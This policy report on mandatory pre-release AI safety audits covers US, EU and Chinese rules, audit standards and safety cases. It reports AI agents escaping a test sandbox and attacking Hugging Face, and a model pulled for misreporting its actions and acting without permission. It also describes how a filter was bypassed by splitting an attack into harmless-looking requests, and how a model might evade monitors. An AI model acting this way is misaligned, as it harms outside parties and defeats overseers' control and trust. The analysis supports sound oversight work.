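# Mandatory safety audits before AI release: what they would require and whether they favour better-designed models

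## What a pre-release safety audit is and what the law requires

In a pre-release safety audit, people who do not work for an artificial intelligence (AI) company examine the company and its model before the public can use the model. The audits cover frontier models, which are general-purpose systems near the limit of what current AI can do. Laws usually identify these models by the amount of computing power used to train them. Auditors see material that outsiders normally do not, such as internal test results and incident logs, and compare what they find with a stated standard.

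For most of the industry's history, developers have tested their own models and chosen which results to publish. The larger ones also write safety frameworks, which are their own rules for identifying, measuring and reducing severe risks. In 2026 lawmakers began to involve outsiders. Illinois made yearly audits compulsory, California passed two laws about auditors, and members of Congress introduced a bill under which government-licensed assessors would judge the largest developers. Most of these measures have yet to take effect, and they would require very little before a release, so mandatory pre-release audits are still mainly a proposal.

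### Five terms and one invented model

Lawmakers and companies use terms such as "audit" and "assessment" loosely. *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026), an explainer from the Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), uses "third-party assessment" for several related practices in which outsiders assess, evaluate, audit or verify. The differences are important, and an invented example makes them easier to see.

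Suppose a company called Calder builds Harrier, a model that writes and repairs software. Calder's safety framework requires staff to test the model's hacking ability on 50 practice computer networks before any release. If the model breaks into more than 10, Calder must add a filter that blocks attack requests, and a senior officer must approve the release.

An **evaluation** is a test of what a model can do or tends to do. Harrier breaks into 14 of the 50 networks with the filter off, and into one with it on. These results apply only to the networks, instructions and model version tested. They do not show whether Calder shipped the same version, or whether the filter also runs on the separate channel for business customers.

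In an **audit**, an outside examiner uses non-public information to check a developer's safety claims, systems and practices against a stated standard. Calder's auditor can open the logs, compare version numbers and interview the staff who ran the tests. The auditor would therefore probably find a missing filter on the business channel, though any other findings would depend on the standard.

A **compliance audit** checks a developer against its own framework. Calder ran all 50 tests, installed the filter everywhere and got the signature, so it passes. The audit doesn't require anyone to ask why the limit is 10 networks rather than three, or how well the filter works against someone trying to beat it.

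Those are the questions for an **adequacy assessment**, in which the assessor judges whether the framework and safeguards are good enough. The assessor brings in a competent hacker, who breaks one attack into a dozen innocent-looking coding requests and gets every one of them past the filter. Calder has followed each rule it wrote, and its safeguards are still inadequate. (The reverse can happen too. An officer who signs two days late has breached the framework without making anybody less safe.)

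None of this keeps Harrier off the market without a **release gate**, a rule that a developer may not release a model until someone has cleared it. How useful a gate is depends on the finding it requires. If Calder needed only a clean compliance audit, it could release Harrier with its weak filter. Without a gate, an adequacy assessment could produce a damning report on a model that customers are already using.

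### Targeted regulation

The American laws and bills are targeted regulation, in that they place duties on a few developers and cover only catastrophic risks. The bill in Congress, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), defines a catastrophic risk narrowly, as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute materially to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The harm must also come about in one of these ways: the model gives help that is not publicly available with a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapon; it commits a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight; or it evades the control of its developer or user.

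The number of companies is also small. The bill's duties vary with the developer's size, and Hendrix (2026), in *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, named OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI among the firms that an earlier draft would have covered.

Because the definition covers only harm from a "single incident", an auditor working to it could ignore a chatbot that gives slightly dangerous medical advice to ten thousand people, since each case is a separate incident. The definition also generally excludes biased or privacy-invading models. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of nine frameworks by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), found that EU rules also cover large-scale manipulation and risks to fundamental rights, and apply to more models than any current US state law.

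Narrow duties spare small companies and let the young auditing profession concentrate on the worst outcomes. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, gave the main objection when he vetoed an earlier bill, SB 1047, in 2024. He wrote that rules for only the largest models could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller specialised models may be equally dangerous.

### State and European rules

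California's SB 53 is the model for much of what followed. Ziosi (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report whose lead writer is Scott Singer, explains the reasoning behind it. Companies hold much of the technical expertise, so the law trusts them to design the safeguards and disclose their evidence, and it gives government bodies the means to verify what they claim. It has applied since 1 January 2026. (CSIS gives January 2027 in passing, which is the start date of New York's law.)

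SB 53 does not require developers to hire an outside auditor. Legislators added that requirement in July 2025 but removed it before the final text. An early version of New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act also required third-party evaluation, but CSIS reports that lawmakers removed the requirement after "fierce opposition". Developers in both states need only disclose whether they used an outside evaluator. The RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026).

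Illinois kept the audit duty in SB 315, which requires an independent audit every year, starting in 2028, and sets rules for the auditor's access and for keeping and publishing the results. This summary comes from *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* by the Transparency Coalition, an advocacy group that offered input on the bill. That involvement is a reason to discount the group's enthusiasm somewhat, but its description of the duty agrees with CSIS's.

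In 2026, California returned to the subject with two laws that, as the Transparency Coalition describes them, govern auditors but don't require developers to hire them. Under SB 813, a state agency convenes working groups to write standards for independent verification organizations (IVOs), private assessors that a government licenses to judge developers' safeguards. AB 1405 creates a register of AI auditors and bars anyone not on it from offering or conducting AI audits. Virginia's HB 797 only directs a legislative commission to study licensing and recommend a bill.

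The EU AI Act requires developers of the most powerful models to evaluate them and reduce the risks, but allows developers to do the evaluations themselves. The Act's Code of Practice is a voluntary document that explains how companies can meet those duties. Companies that sign it must use third-party evaluators unless their model is similar to one already considered safe or they cannot find adequate experts. The second exception could apply often while there are so few evaluators.

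Under Article 93 of the Act, the European Commission can also request that a company restrict, withdraw or recall a model, and under Article 101 it can fine a company that refuses. No American state law provides this power. Companies do not, however, need the Commission's clearance before they launch a model.

### Federal policy: voluntary schemes and two bills

President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026 came closest to a federal pre-release check, but participation is optional for developers. According to the law firm McDermott's summary, *New executive order shifts US AI policy toward national security*, the Treasury, the National Security Agency and the federal cybersecurity agency are to build a classified test of models' hacking abilities and set the level at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". They are also to design a voluntary framework for developers to deal with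 the government before release. The framework was due by 1 August, according to Latham & Watkins' *President Trump Signs Executive Order Establishing AI Cybersecurity and Frontier Model Framework* (2026).

A participating developer gives the government up to 30 days with the model before other trusted partners receive it. A May draft allowed 90 days, and BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026) reports that some industry officials pushed for 14. Trump pulled that draft amid concerns about American competitiveness, according to Morrison Foerster's *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers*. Alston & Bird's *New Executive Order Promotes AI Innovation While Strengthening Cybersecurity Defenses* stresses that the signed order expressly disclaims any authority to create licences, preclearance or permits for AI models.

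That disclaimer seems inconsistent with what the government did the same month. On 12 June it issued an export control directive that blocked non-US citizens from two Anthropic models, Mythos and Fable, CSIS reports. *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*, a paper from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), says the government also asked OpenAI to hold back GPT-5.6 temporarily, and calls the result a "de facto" licensing scheme. So the government can delay a release when it wants to, but it has no settled procedure for deciding when to do so, and no audit informs the decision.

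The White House Accord on Super Intelligence followed on 29 September. Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed it, and Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes it as voluntary. The one-page document commits each company to internal controls, an internal team that checks them, an independent external auditor or evaluator, and an independent committee of the board. The external auditor must assess whether the controls "are operating as intended", according to *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* in The Western Journal, a partisan outlet that quotes the document at length. This means as the company intended, so in Calder's case an auditor could confirm that the filter was running as designed and do nothing more. The Accord also does not establish a common government-appointed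 auditor or a single testing method, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out.

The proposed FRONTIER Act would require yearly compliance audits of large developers and continuing adequacy assessments of the largest. The proposed Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in 2025, would require developers to submit their most powerful models to the Department of Energy for testing before putting them on the market, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*.

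| Measure | Status, December 2026 | Must an outsider look? | Does anyone have to judge adequacy? | Can it stop a release? | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | In force | No; the developer discloses whether it used one | No | No | CSIS |
| California SB 813 | Enacted 2026; standards still to come | No; it prepares standards for assessors | No | No | Transparency Coalition |
| California AB 1405 | Enacted 2026 | No; it registers auditors | No | No | Transparency Coalition |
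| New York RAISE Act | Enacted; effective 1 January 2027 | No; disclosure only | No | No | CSIS |
| Illinois SB 315 | Enacted; audits from 2028 | Yes, every year | No, on ARI's reading | No | Transparency Coalition, ARI |
| EU AI Act | In force | No; internal evaluation is enough | The developer must assess and reduce risks | Yes, by Commission intervention; no prior clearance | CSIS; Articles 93 and 101 of the Act |
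| EU Code of Practice | Voluntary | Yes for signatories, with two exceptions | The developer does, against its own risk tiers | No power of its own | CSIS |
| Executive order of 2 June | Voluntary | Government agencies, if the developer agrees | No; the test measures hacking ability | No | McDermott, Alston & Bird |
| White House Accord | Voluntary | Yes, as a promise | No; only whether controls work "as intended" | No | The Western Journal |
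| FRONTIER Act | Bill, in committee | Yes | Yes, for the largest developers | Only by emergency order | FRONTIER Act |
| AI Risk Evaluation Act | Bill | Yes, the Department of Energy | The government tests the model | Yes, until the developer submits to testing | Biometric Update |

### Does any US law or proposal require adequate safety?

ARI claims that "no law on the books and no proposal on offer" requires a developer's safety practices to address the risks adequately. If that is right, every American measure in the table could work as intended without preventing the release of a badly protected model.

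Existing law supports the claim. California and New York require developers to publish frameworks and assessments. Illinois also requires an auditor, but according to the Transparency Coalition, the auditor's job is to verify that a company complies with its safety protocols and the law.

Section 5 of the proposed FRONTIER Act would require the largest developers to retain a licensed IVO to assess whether their framework, governance, monitoring and safeguards are adequate. The IVO would report at least every six months, to the developer and an Under Secretary of Commerce at the same time, listing any deficiencies and recommended corrections. The developer would have 14 days to describe what it has done or intends to do about them. Within another seven days, the IVO would give a signed opinion on whether that is enough, and the developer would have to send the opinion to the Under Secretary.

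The procedure ends there. The bill sets penalties of up to $1 million per violation, with each day counted separately. The listed violations include failing to retain an IVO, denying it access and skipping the reply, but not receiving an opinion that the safeguards are inadequate. On the face of the penalty clause, a developer could file that opinion on time, keep selling the model and owe no penalty.

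Other parts of the bill, however, may give officials more power over developers. The Under Secretary must set minimum requirements for safety frameworks, which large developers would have to meet, and a strict official could make those requirements substantive. The Under Secretary must also make rules on "circumstances mandating corrective action or loss of license". That wording might support an order to fix a deficiency, but it appears in a subsection on licensing IVOs, and a developer's lawyers would surely argue that it binds only the IVOs. The Secretary of Commerce could also suspend a model by emergency order, but only if the catastrophic risk is imminent.

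The bill requires an assessment of a company's protocols, but the assessment does not have to be favourable. CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* overstates this requirement by saying that an independent organization would "have to determine" that the protocols are rigorous enough. Fathom (2026), the nonprofit that developed the IVO idea, supports the bill but asked for more ways to push companies to close identified gaps early "rather than only once a catastrophe is imminent".

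The Hawley-Blumenthal bill, by contrast, would hold a model back for testing. But as Biometric Update describes it, the condition for going to market is submitting to the test, which is weaker than a duty to have adequate safeguards.

ARI is right about the statutes but a little too sweeping about the proposals. Its paper is undated, but it discusses the release restrictions of June 2026. The *Section-by-Section Summary Great American Artificial Intelligence Act (Discussion Draft)*, from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, shows that by then a discussion draft of 4 June had already proposed having adequacy judged, and had defined both IVOs and "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation". A narrower version of ARI's complaint still holds, because the FRONTIER Act would require developers to find out whether their safeguards are adequate but would not clearly require them to make those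 safeguards adequate.

### Why some want a mandate and others resist one

The basic argument for mandatory audits is that developers have a conflict of interest. A company that has spent billions on a model is badly placed to judge whether to delay its release. Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who chaired the EU Code's working group on technical risk mitigation, says companies should not "grade their own homework". CDT adds that outsiders bring a wider range of expertise and may see risks that an internal team misses.

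According to ARI, all three of the top AI companies have dropped voluntary safety promises or found ways around them within two years, and no outside rule required them to keep those promises. The Transparency Coalition says the later attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, made the need for safeguards obvious to the wider world. OpenAI now supports the FRONTIER Act's independent audits, though CBS News notes that it has not endorsed the whole bill.

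Trump objects that restraints would make the United States lose its lead. His administration's AI Action Plan of 2025 opens with a call to remove "red tape and onerous regulation", and he presented the Accord as corporate "self-policing", according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026). In *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, Basu (2026) summed up the president's terms to the companies as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

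That position is different from opposition to state laws, though people sometimes lump the two together. Representative Erin Houchin, an Indiana Republican and a sponsor of the FRONTIER Act, warned that "a patchwork of fifty different state laws" would leave the country behind China, as FedScoop's *Bipartisan 'Great American AI Act' draft proposes new federal AI governance framework* reported. She objects to having many sets of rules but is willing to have one.

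Even CDT, which wants outside scrutiny, concedes that it is "notoriously difficult" to build evaluations that reliably measure what assessors want to measure. A mandate would make the results official without improving the tests, which is worse than nothing if the tests are bad enough.

### The FRONTIER Act in Congress

The FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, began as the safety provisions of the Great American AI Act, a 269-page discussion draft that Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released on 4 June 2026. Saxena (2026) explains in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that they split up the draft because a single bill that broad would have gone to as many as eight House committees.

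Obernolte, Trahan and four other sponsors, three from each party, introduced the FRONTIER Act on 23 July. LegiScan's tracking page, *FRONTIER Act* (2026), shows that the bill went to the Energy and Commerce Committee and the Science Committee that day, with no further action by early September. Later in September, Obernolte said he hoped for a hearing in November and that the parts of the package could be recombined for a floor vote in December.

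The midterm elections changed the politics of the bill. Democrats won both chambers, with at least 259 seats to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*. They also cite a Politico report that Trahan was rewriting the bill and might advance it without Obernolte, who had not agreed to the changes. Her version would widen the duty to report incidents. It would also require audits and disclosures covering recursive self-improvement, the use of AI to create its own successors with little human involvement.

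The largest change is that the rewrite would override only state laws that are less strict than the federal one. As introduced, the FRONTIER Act would stop states from imposing new substantive obligations on developers for risk transparency, outside auditing and incident reporting. Trahan's office told Saxena that the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois would be "federalized", so Illinois's audit requirement could disappear before anyone had carried out an audit under it. Under the rewrite, Illinois could keep that requirement, and another state could go further and add a release gate.

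H.R. 9925 will lapse if it is not enacted before this Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and its sponsors would then have to reintroduce it under a new number. Democrats will control the committees in the next Congress, but Trump will still be able to veto the bill. If he did and every member voted, an override would take 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate. On these results, that would require the support of about 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate.

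## Setting what is examined, when, and the standard for passing

Whichever version of the federal bill survives, lawmakers have to decide before any audit starts what auditors will examine, when they will examine it, and what result counts as a pass. Even a careful audit can miss the danger completely if it examines the wrong thing or takes place at the wrong time.

### The model, the product or the company

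The narrowest audit would examine the model alone. At Calder, that means testing Harrier with its filter off. An auditor can easily repeat this test, and it shows roughly what a thief could do with a stolen copy, since a thief would not keep the filter. It does not reliably show what Calder's customers can do, because they use Harrier with the filter on.

An auditor examining the product has to test the model together with its filter, tools and instructions. The auditor may have several products to test, as Calder's separate channel for business customers shows. Daniel King, a research fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, thinks the model may eventually stop being the right thing to regulate. Controls on the model don't cover how customers later adapt it or how it behaves in use.

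The FRONTIER Act makes the company the subject of the audit. Of the three options, only this one covers faults outside the model, such as a manager who ignores a warning. The risk is that auditors could end up only reading policy documents.

Someone still has to test the model. OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026 because internal tests showed that it was less honest than its predecessor about which actions it had taken, and that it pushed ahead with tasks without asking permission. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) quotes the company's head of safety systems on both faults in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*. An auditor could not have found either fault by reading a governance policy. It therefore makes sense to audit the company, with tests of the model and its products as part of the evidence.

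### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke out of their test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a real company, although nobody had instructed them to. (An agent is a model that carries out multi-step tasks using tools such as a web browser or a program that runs code.) According to the New York Times report *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn't Doing Enough About Security* (Frenkel, Volz and Freedman, 2026), OpenAI's agents also attacked other organisations, and Google, Meta and Anthropic have disclosed escapes and attacks by their own models.

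A check at public release would have missed this. The agents did the damage while OpenAI was still testing them, and the faults were in the test's containment and monitoring, which are not part of the product customers receive.

Frenkel and colleagues report that, months earlier, two OpenAI employees had emailed executives to say the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. The executives replied that the tests had to move as fast as possible so that the models could be released on time. This account relies on employees who spoke anonymously, though the reporters saw the messages. If it is accurate, the release date was one cause of the weak monitoring, and a legal check tied to the same date could add to the rush.

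After the incident, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning (training in which a model earns rewards for completing tasks) for two weeks on the models it meant to deploy. It kept its largest planned training run on hold for longer. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) attributes these steps both to the incident and to early evidence that a coming model, Astra, might be critically dangerous at hacking. OpenAI also began continuously monitoring models' activity while they used tools, aiming to raise an alert within 30 minutes. It estimates that this adds 20% to the computing cost of the work it monitors.

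By November, OpenAI had concluded that it should train frontier models with no live internet access. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), it also said that the incident showed why it should not rely on sandboxes alone, which are closed computing environments meant to limit what a model can reach.

The incident also complicates the case for mandatory testing. The agents attacked Hugging Face during a test, so a law that required more tests of dangerous abilities without checking where companies run them could cause more such incidents.

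### Four moments for a check

Before training, an auditor can examine the sandbox, the monitoring and the plan for stopping a run that goes wrong, all of which failed in July, but there is no finished model to test. The next check comes before internal use, when Harrier exists and Calder's engineers are about to give it access to the company's own code and computers. A check before public release can cover the finished product, but by then the model has been in use inside the company for months.

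The fourth moment for an audit is after a substantial modification. Calder might clear Harrier for writing code and, a month later, let it send emails and make payments. The earlier audit would not have covered those new actions.

Developers' own policies already call for testing at several of these points. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, compared the policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* and found that companies typically planned evaluations during training, before deployment and after it. OpenAI now requires a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use, and another before it moves to external use. These are the company's own reviews, though, and the written rules can be narrower than the practice. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* covers models the company has deployed externally, and internal ones only "in some cases", for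 risks that arise when a model gets around oversight. An auditor who checked compliance with that document alone would have little reason to look at most internal use.

The FRONTIER Act is better on this point because the assessor's duties expressly cover risks from the largest developers' internal use of their models. Its weakness is that none of the assessor's six-monthly reports has to come before training, internal use or release. OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra less than a month after releasing GPT-6 Astra, so a six-month cycle could easily span several models. The bill does require an extra report within seven days if the assessor finds that new abilities or changes to a model have invalidated an earlier favourable finding, but this helps only if the assessor learns of the change in time.

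The bill's definition of "substantial modification" needs work too. It covers a significant change in how a developer deploys a model, such as adding a feature or releasing the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), but only if the change "necessitates" an assessment of catastrophic risk. This is close to circular, since the developer has to know whether a change is dangerous to know whether to assess the danger. The definition also does not clearly cover a developer that retrains a model and deploys it exactly as before. The Under Secretary of Commerce would have 180 days after enactment to write criteria, which could fix both problems.

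If a law could require only one check, the best time would be before the company uses the model internally. The model is complete enough to test by then, and failing it can still prevent harm both inside and outside the company. But a check at that point would have come too late to protect Hugging Face, so someone also has to examine the test environment before the first dangerous test begins.

### Passing by the developer's own framework

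The easiest standard to apply is the one the developer wrote, as in a compliance audit. Applying it requires no new science, and two auditors with the same records should reach the same conclusion.

The FRONTIER Act lists what a large developer's framework must address, including the thresholds at which a model's abilities could pose a catastrophic risk and how the company decides whether to release a model or use it internally. The developer picks the thresholds, subject to any minimum the Under Secretary sets, and can change them. It must publish a justification within 30 days of making a significant change to its framework. Harrier broke into 14 networks, which is above Calder's limit of 10. Calder could raise the limit to 15 on the day before release, ship without the filter, and publish its justification a month later.

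The cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra shows that a company's own standard can lead it to cancel a model. But OpenAI gave up fairly little by doing so. It already had a strong model on the market, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the new one would not have been good for users. A company would be under the greatest pressure to change its own limits when a dangerous model is also one that customers badly want.

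### Passing a fixed test: China's standard

A regulator can prescribe the test and the passing score instead of letting the developer set the limits. China has done this for chatbots and other services that generate content for the public. *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (TC260-003, 2024) was the first detailed version. It came from TC260, the national committee that writes China's cybersecurity standards.

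Under TC260-003, a company builds a bank of at least 2,000 questions covering 31 listed risks and updates it at least once a month. It puts at least 1,000 randomly chosen questions to the model, and people judge the answers. At least 90% of the answers must contain none of the 31 risks. The company repeats the test using keyword searches and again using software that classifies text, and must meet the 90% threshold each time.

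Another test covers refusals. The company draws at least 300 questions from a bank of 500 that the model should refuse, and the model must refuse 95% of them. The company then draws 300 from another bank of 500 that the model should answer, on subjects such as Chinese history, gender and health, and the model may refuse no more than 5%. The second limit prevents a company from passing with a model that refuses everything.

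The successor, GB/T 45654-2025 (State Administration for Market Regulation and Standardization Administration of China, *Cybersecurity Technology*, 2025), took effect on 1 November 2025. It still requires the 90% rate. The question counts and refusal rates are largely unchanged, but they now appear in an appendix marked "for reference".

These numbers are less strict than they look. A 90% pass rate allows 100 bad answers in 1,000, and the standard does not require them to be spread evenly across risks. The bank needs only 50 questions on a risk such as the promotion of terrorism, so a sample of 1,000 from a bank of 2,000 would include about 25 of them. A model could give a prohibited answer to every question on four such risks and still score 90%. The refusal test would catch a failure that large, but a model that answered every forbidden question on a single risk could pass both tests.

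The test's coverage matters even more. The 31 risks include subverting state power, harming the national image, discrimination and copyright infringement. TC260-003 tells companies to pay attention to AI that can deceive people, copy itself, write malware or help make biological and chemical weapons, but it doesn't list those dangers among the 31 risks. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University that translated both documents, concludes in *Translation Snapshot Chinese Generative AI Safety Standards* (2025) that the standards reflect Chinese leaders' worries about output the Communist Party finds objectionable. It also doubts how far companies in a hurry will follow them. Under the 2024 version, a company could carry out the whole assessment itself.

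Even so, a company can read the Chinese standard and know what score it needs, which it cannot do with the American bills. Two assessors with the same questions and the same rules for judging answers would usually reach the same verdict. But the company also knows what to train for, and a danger that no question covers does not affect the score.

### Passing if the benefits outweigh the risks

The FRONTIER Act's standard for the largest developers is "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation", which it defines as mitigation "adequate to ensure that the anticipated benefits" of a model "outweigh its level of catastrophic risk". The Act contains no scores, but the assessor must consider the probability and magnitude of both the benefits and the risk.

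Weighing benefits makes sense because every useful model carries some risk, and a model that speeds up the search for vaccines may justify more risk than one that writes advertisements.

The first difficulty is deciding which risks to count. A catastrophic risk has to be "foreseeable and material", but the bill sets no numerical threshold for either word. A one-in-10,000 chance of killing a thousand people might be material to one assessor and negligible to another. The bill also excludes information that is publicly accessible elsewhere "in a substantially similar form". Suppose a model uses facts from 40 published papers on a dangerous virus to write clear laboratory instructions that were not themselves public. One assessor could reasonably leave that risk out, while another could treat it as the most serious one the model poses.

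Assessors who agree on which risks to count can still disagree about how to weigh them against the benefits. Suppose two assessors examine Harrier, and both think the worst plausible attack would cost $40 billion. One puts the chance of such an attack at 1 in 1,000 each year, and the other at 1 in 50. They also count benefits differently. One includes everything customers gain from Harrier, or $5 billion a year, while the other includes only what customers gain over the rival model they would otherwise use, or $500 million a year.

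| Benefits counted | Attack has a 1-in-1,000 chance (expected loss $40 million a year) | Attack has a 1-in-50 chance (expected loss $800 million a year) |
|---|---|---|
| All gains to customers: $5 billion | Pass | Pass |
| Gains over a rival model: $500 million | Pass | Fail |

All four calculations are reasonable, and the bill does not rule out any of them. Two good assessors would therefore probably agree about a very safe model or a clearly unsafe one, but could easily disagree about the models in between. The Under Secretary, who must set minimum requirements for assessments under the bill, could use them to reduce this disagreement. But each applicant for an assessor's licence also proposes its own metrics and methods, so the government could end up approving several ways to do the calculation.

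The definition also permits strange results. On the more generous count of benefits, Harrier would pass if its chance of causing a $40 billion disaster were anything under one in eight each year. I doubt any assessor would approve that, but one who refused would be applying a stricter standard than the bill's. Or suppose the $40 million expected loss is the figure with the filter off, and Calder could remove most of that loss with a filter costing $100,000 a year. On a literal reading, Calder does not need the filter, because Harrier's benefits already outweigh its risks. Congress could close that gap by adding a sentence that requires developers to adopt any safeguard that costs less than the harm it prevents.

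### Passing with a safety case

A safety case puts the burden of argument on the developer. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, define one as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. The method comes from industries where accidents can kill people. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) treats a system as safe enough if it does not pose unacceptable risk, so someone still has to decide how much risk is acceptable.

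Suppose a regulator does so and tells Calder that the chance of Harrier attacking an outside computer during a year of internal use must be no more than one in 1,000. Calder expects its engineers to run 100,000 sessions that year. It bases its case on three claims.

| Claim | Evidence | Remaining doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Harrier rarely tries to attack anything outside | No attempts in 5,000 recorded sessions | A model that tried once in every 2,000 sessions would still have about an 8% chance of a clean record |
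| The monitor stops most attempts | It caught 194 of 200 attempts that staff planted | Harrier may invent attempts unlike the planted ones |
| The sandbox stops most of what the monitor misses | Hired hackers attacked it for three weeks and estimated that one attempt in 100 would get out | The estimate is largely judgement, and Harrier may find gaps the hackers did not |

Calder fails, even though each piece of evidence sounds reassuring. The assessor takes the cautious figure of one attempt in 2,000 sessions, which gives 50 attempts in the year. The monitor misses 3% of them, or 1.5, and one in 100 of those gets past the sandbox. The expected number of attacks is therefore 0.015 a year, or roughly a 1.5% chance of an attack, which is 15 times the limit.

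The developer also learns that it would help to cut the number of sessions to about 6,600, record 75,000 clean sessions instead of 5,000, or improve the monitor or the sandbox. The most serious doubt, which is harder to quantify, is that the calculation treats the monitor and the sandbox as independent. A model clever enough to find a hole in the sandbox may also be clever enough to hide what it did from the monitor.

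OpenAI moved towards this method on 28 September 2026. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* says that structured safety documentation should be required before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. It calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and admits that making them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power would be hard, because new and complex behaviour emerges at each new level of capability. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* notes that the guidelines cover only frontier reinforcement learning runs, not internal or external deployment.

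The review procedure is fairly strict for a voluntary scheme. A colleague from another team writes a dissenting report on possible flaws in the argument, and the training team has to reply. Senior leaders then review the case, and each can veto the run. Auditors must have enough access to verify the argument, according to 卜淑情 (Bu Shuqing) in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a Chinese news report on the guidelines. But the leaders who hold the vetoes are OpenAI's own executives, and without a stated limit like the one in Calder's case, each would have to decide for themselves how much risk is too much.

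Outsiders have begun to test claims of this kind. In November OpenAI agreed to let Apollo Research, a firm that studies deception by AI models, place a team of six inside the company for four months. The team will assess four claims: that training did not reward subversion, that strong tests do not provoke it, that models have not attempted it in internal use, and that the reasoning behind it would be detectable. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors but says their access falls short of what Altman promised in September. Because the claims are precise enough for an outsider to find one false, they are more useful than a general assurance that a model is safe.

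Of the four standards, the safety case with a stated limit seems best for dangerous abilities, because the developer must set out its doubts and the assessor can measure them against the limit. It works even better with a few fixed tests as a minimum, so that a developer cannot excuse a terrible score with a skilful argument.

### Is the science ready for a binding standard?

One objection to all of this is that nobody yet knows how to measure these risks well enough to base a law on the measurements. King praises the FRONTIER Act for leaving technical criteria out of the statute, because any written today would become "at best quantitatively misguided". David Robinson, who wrote the safety reports for 12 OpenAI launches and then resigned, wants AI companies to be as careful as nuclear plants, but he thinks new laws will not be enough without a new science of controlling autonomous systems,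 according to The News' *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits*.

OpenAI's latest proposal suggests the objectors have a point. The company wants rival developers to agree on capability thresholds and to show that their safeguards are adequate before crossing each one. The first check would cover how well people can monitor a model. But *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), an AI-assisted news summary, points out that the company has not specified the threshold or how a developer would pass. Legislators are unlikely to do better if one of the richest AI companies cannot yet define the standard for passing.

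Supporters of a standard can reply that companies will develop better measurements once they need them to release a product. OpenAI's conduct since July gives some support to this claim. It began to require stronger evidence of good behaviour throughout training, and in the same period it expanded its monitoring, started writing safety cases and worked on better ways to measure how easily people can monitor a model. OpenAI says the requirements slow its releases. But a public embarrassment, rather than a law, prompted these changes, and it is too early to know whether the new methods work.

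China's experience is less encouraging. The successor to TC260-003 came out more than a year later and still had no category for deception, self-replication or weapons. CSET's translators note that it had much more detail than an earlier draft on matters such as personal information and copyright. The regulators improved the tests they already had. A standard probably encourages research, but mainly into whatever it measures, so a law that leaves out loss of control is unlikely to produce good tests for it.

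A statute could also set the level of risk the public will accept and leave a regulator to update the tests each year. Mowshowitz reports that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to set up their own standards body by early 2027. That body could supply some of the testing methods, but it would be unwise to let the companies also choose the acceptable level of risk.

The law would still need a rule for inconclusive evidence, which is common because the science is immature. Suppose Calder's tests cannot distinguish a one-in-1,000 risk from a one-in-50 risk. Harrier would pass if the assessor had to prove it dangerous, but fail if Calder had to prove it safe.

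## Choosing, paying and checking the auditors

When the evidence is inconclusive, the assessor has to use judgement. Calder would prefer an assessor who gives it the benefit of the doubt, and an assessor who wants next year's contract will know that. The audit can therefore go wrong without anyone lying. One assessor might accept 200 planted attempts as a fair test of Calder's monitor where a stricter one would ask for 2,000, and each could defend the choice.

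### Four ways to appoint an auditor

| Arrangement | Who selects the auditor? | Who pays? | Who supervises? | Who can dismiss? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private auditor | The developer | The developer | Often nobody outside the profession | The developer |
| Licensed IVO | The developer, from a list of licensed firms | The developer, in practice | The government | The developer can end the contract; the government can revoke the licence |
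| Industry-funded standards body | The body | All the developers, through a levy | A government agency | The body or the agency |
| Government evaluator | The government | Taxpayers | Officials and legislators | The government |

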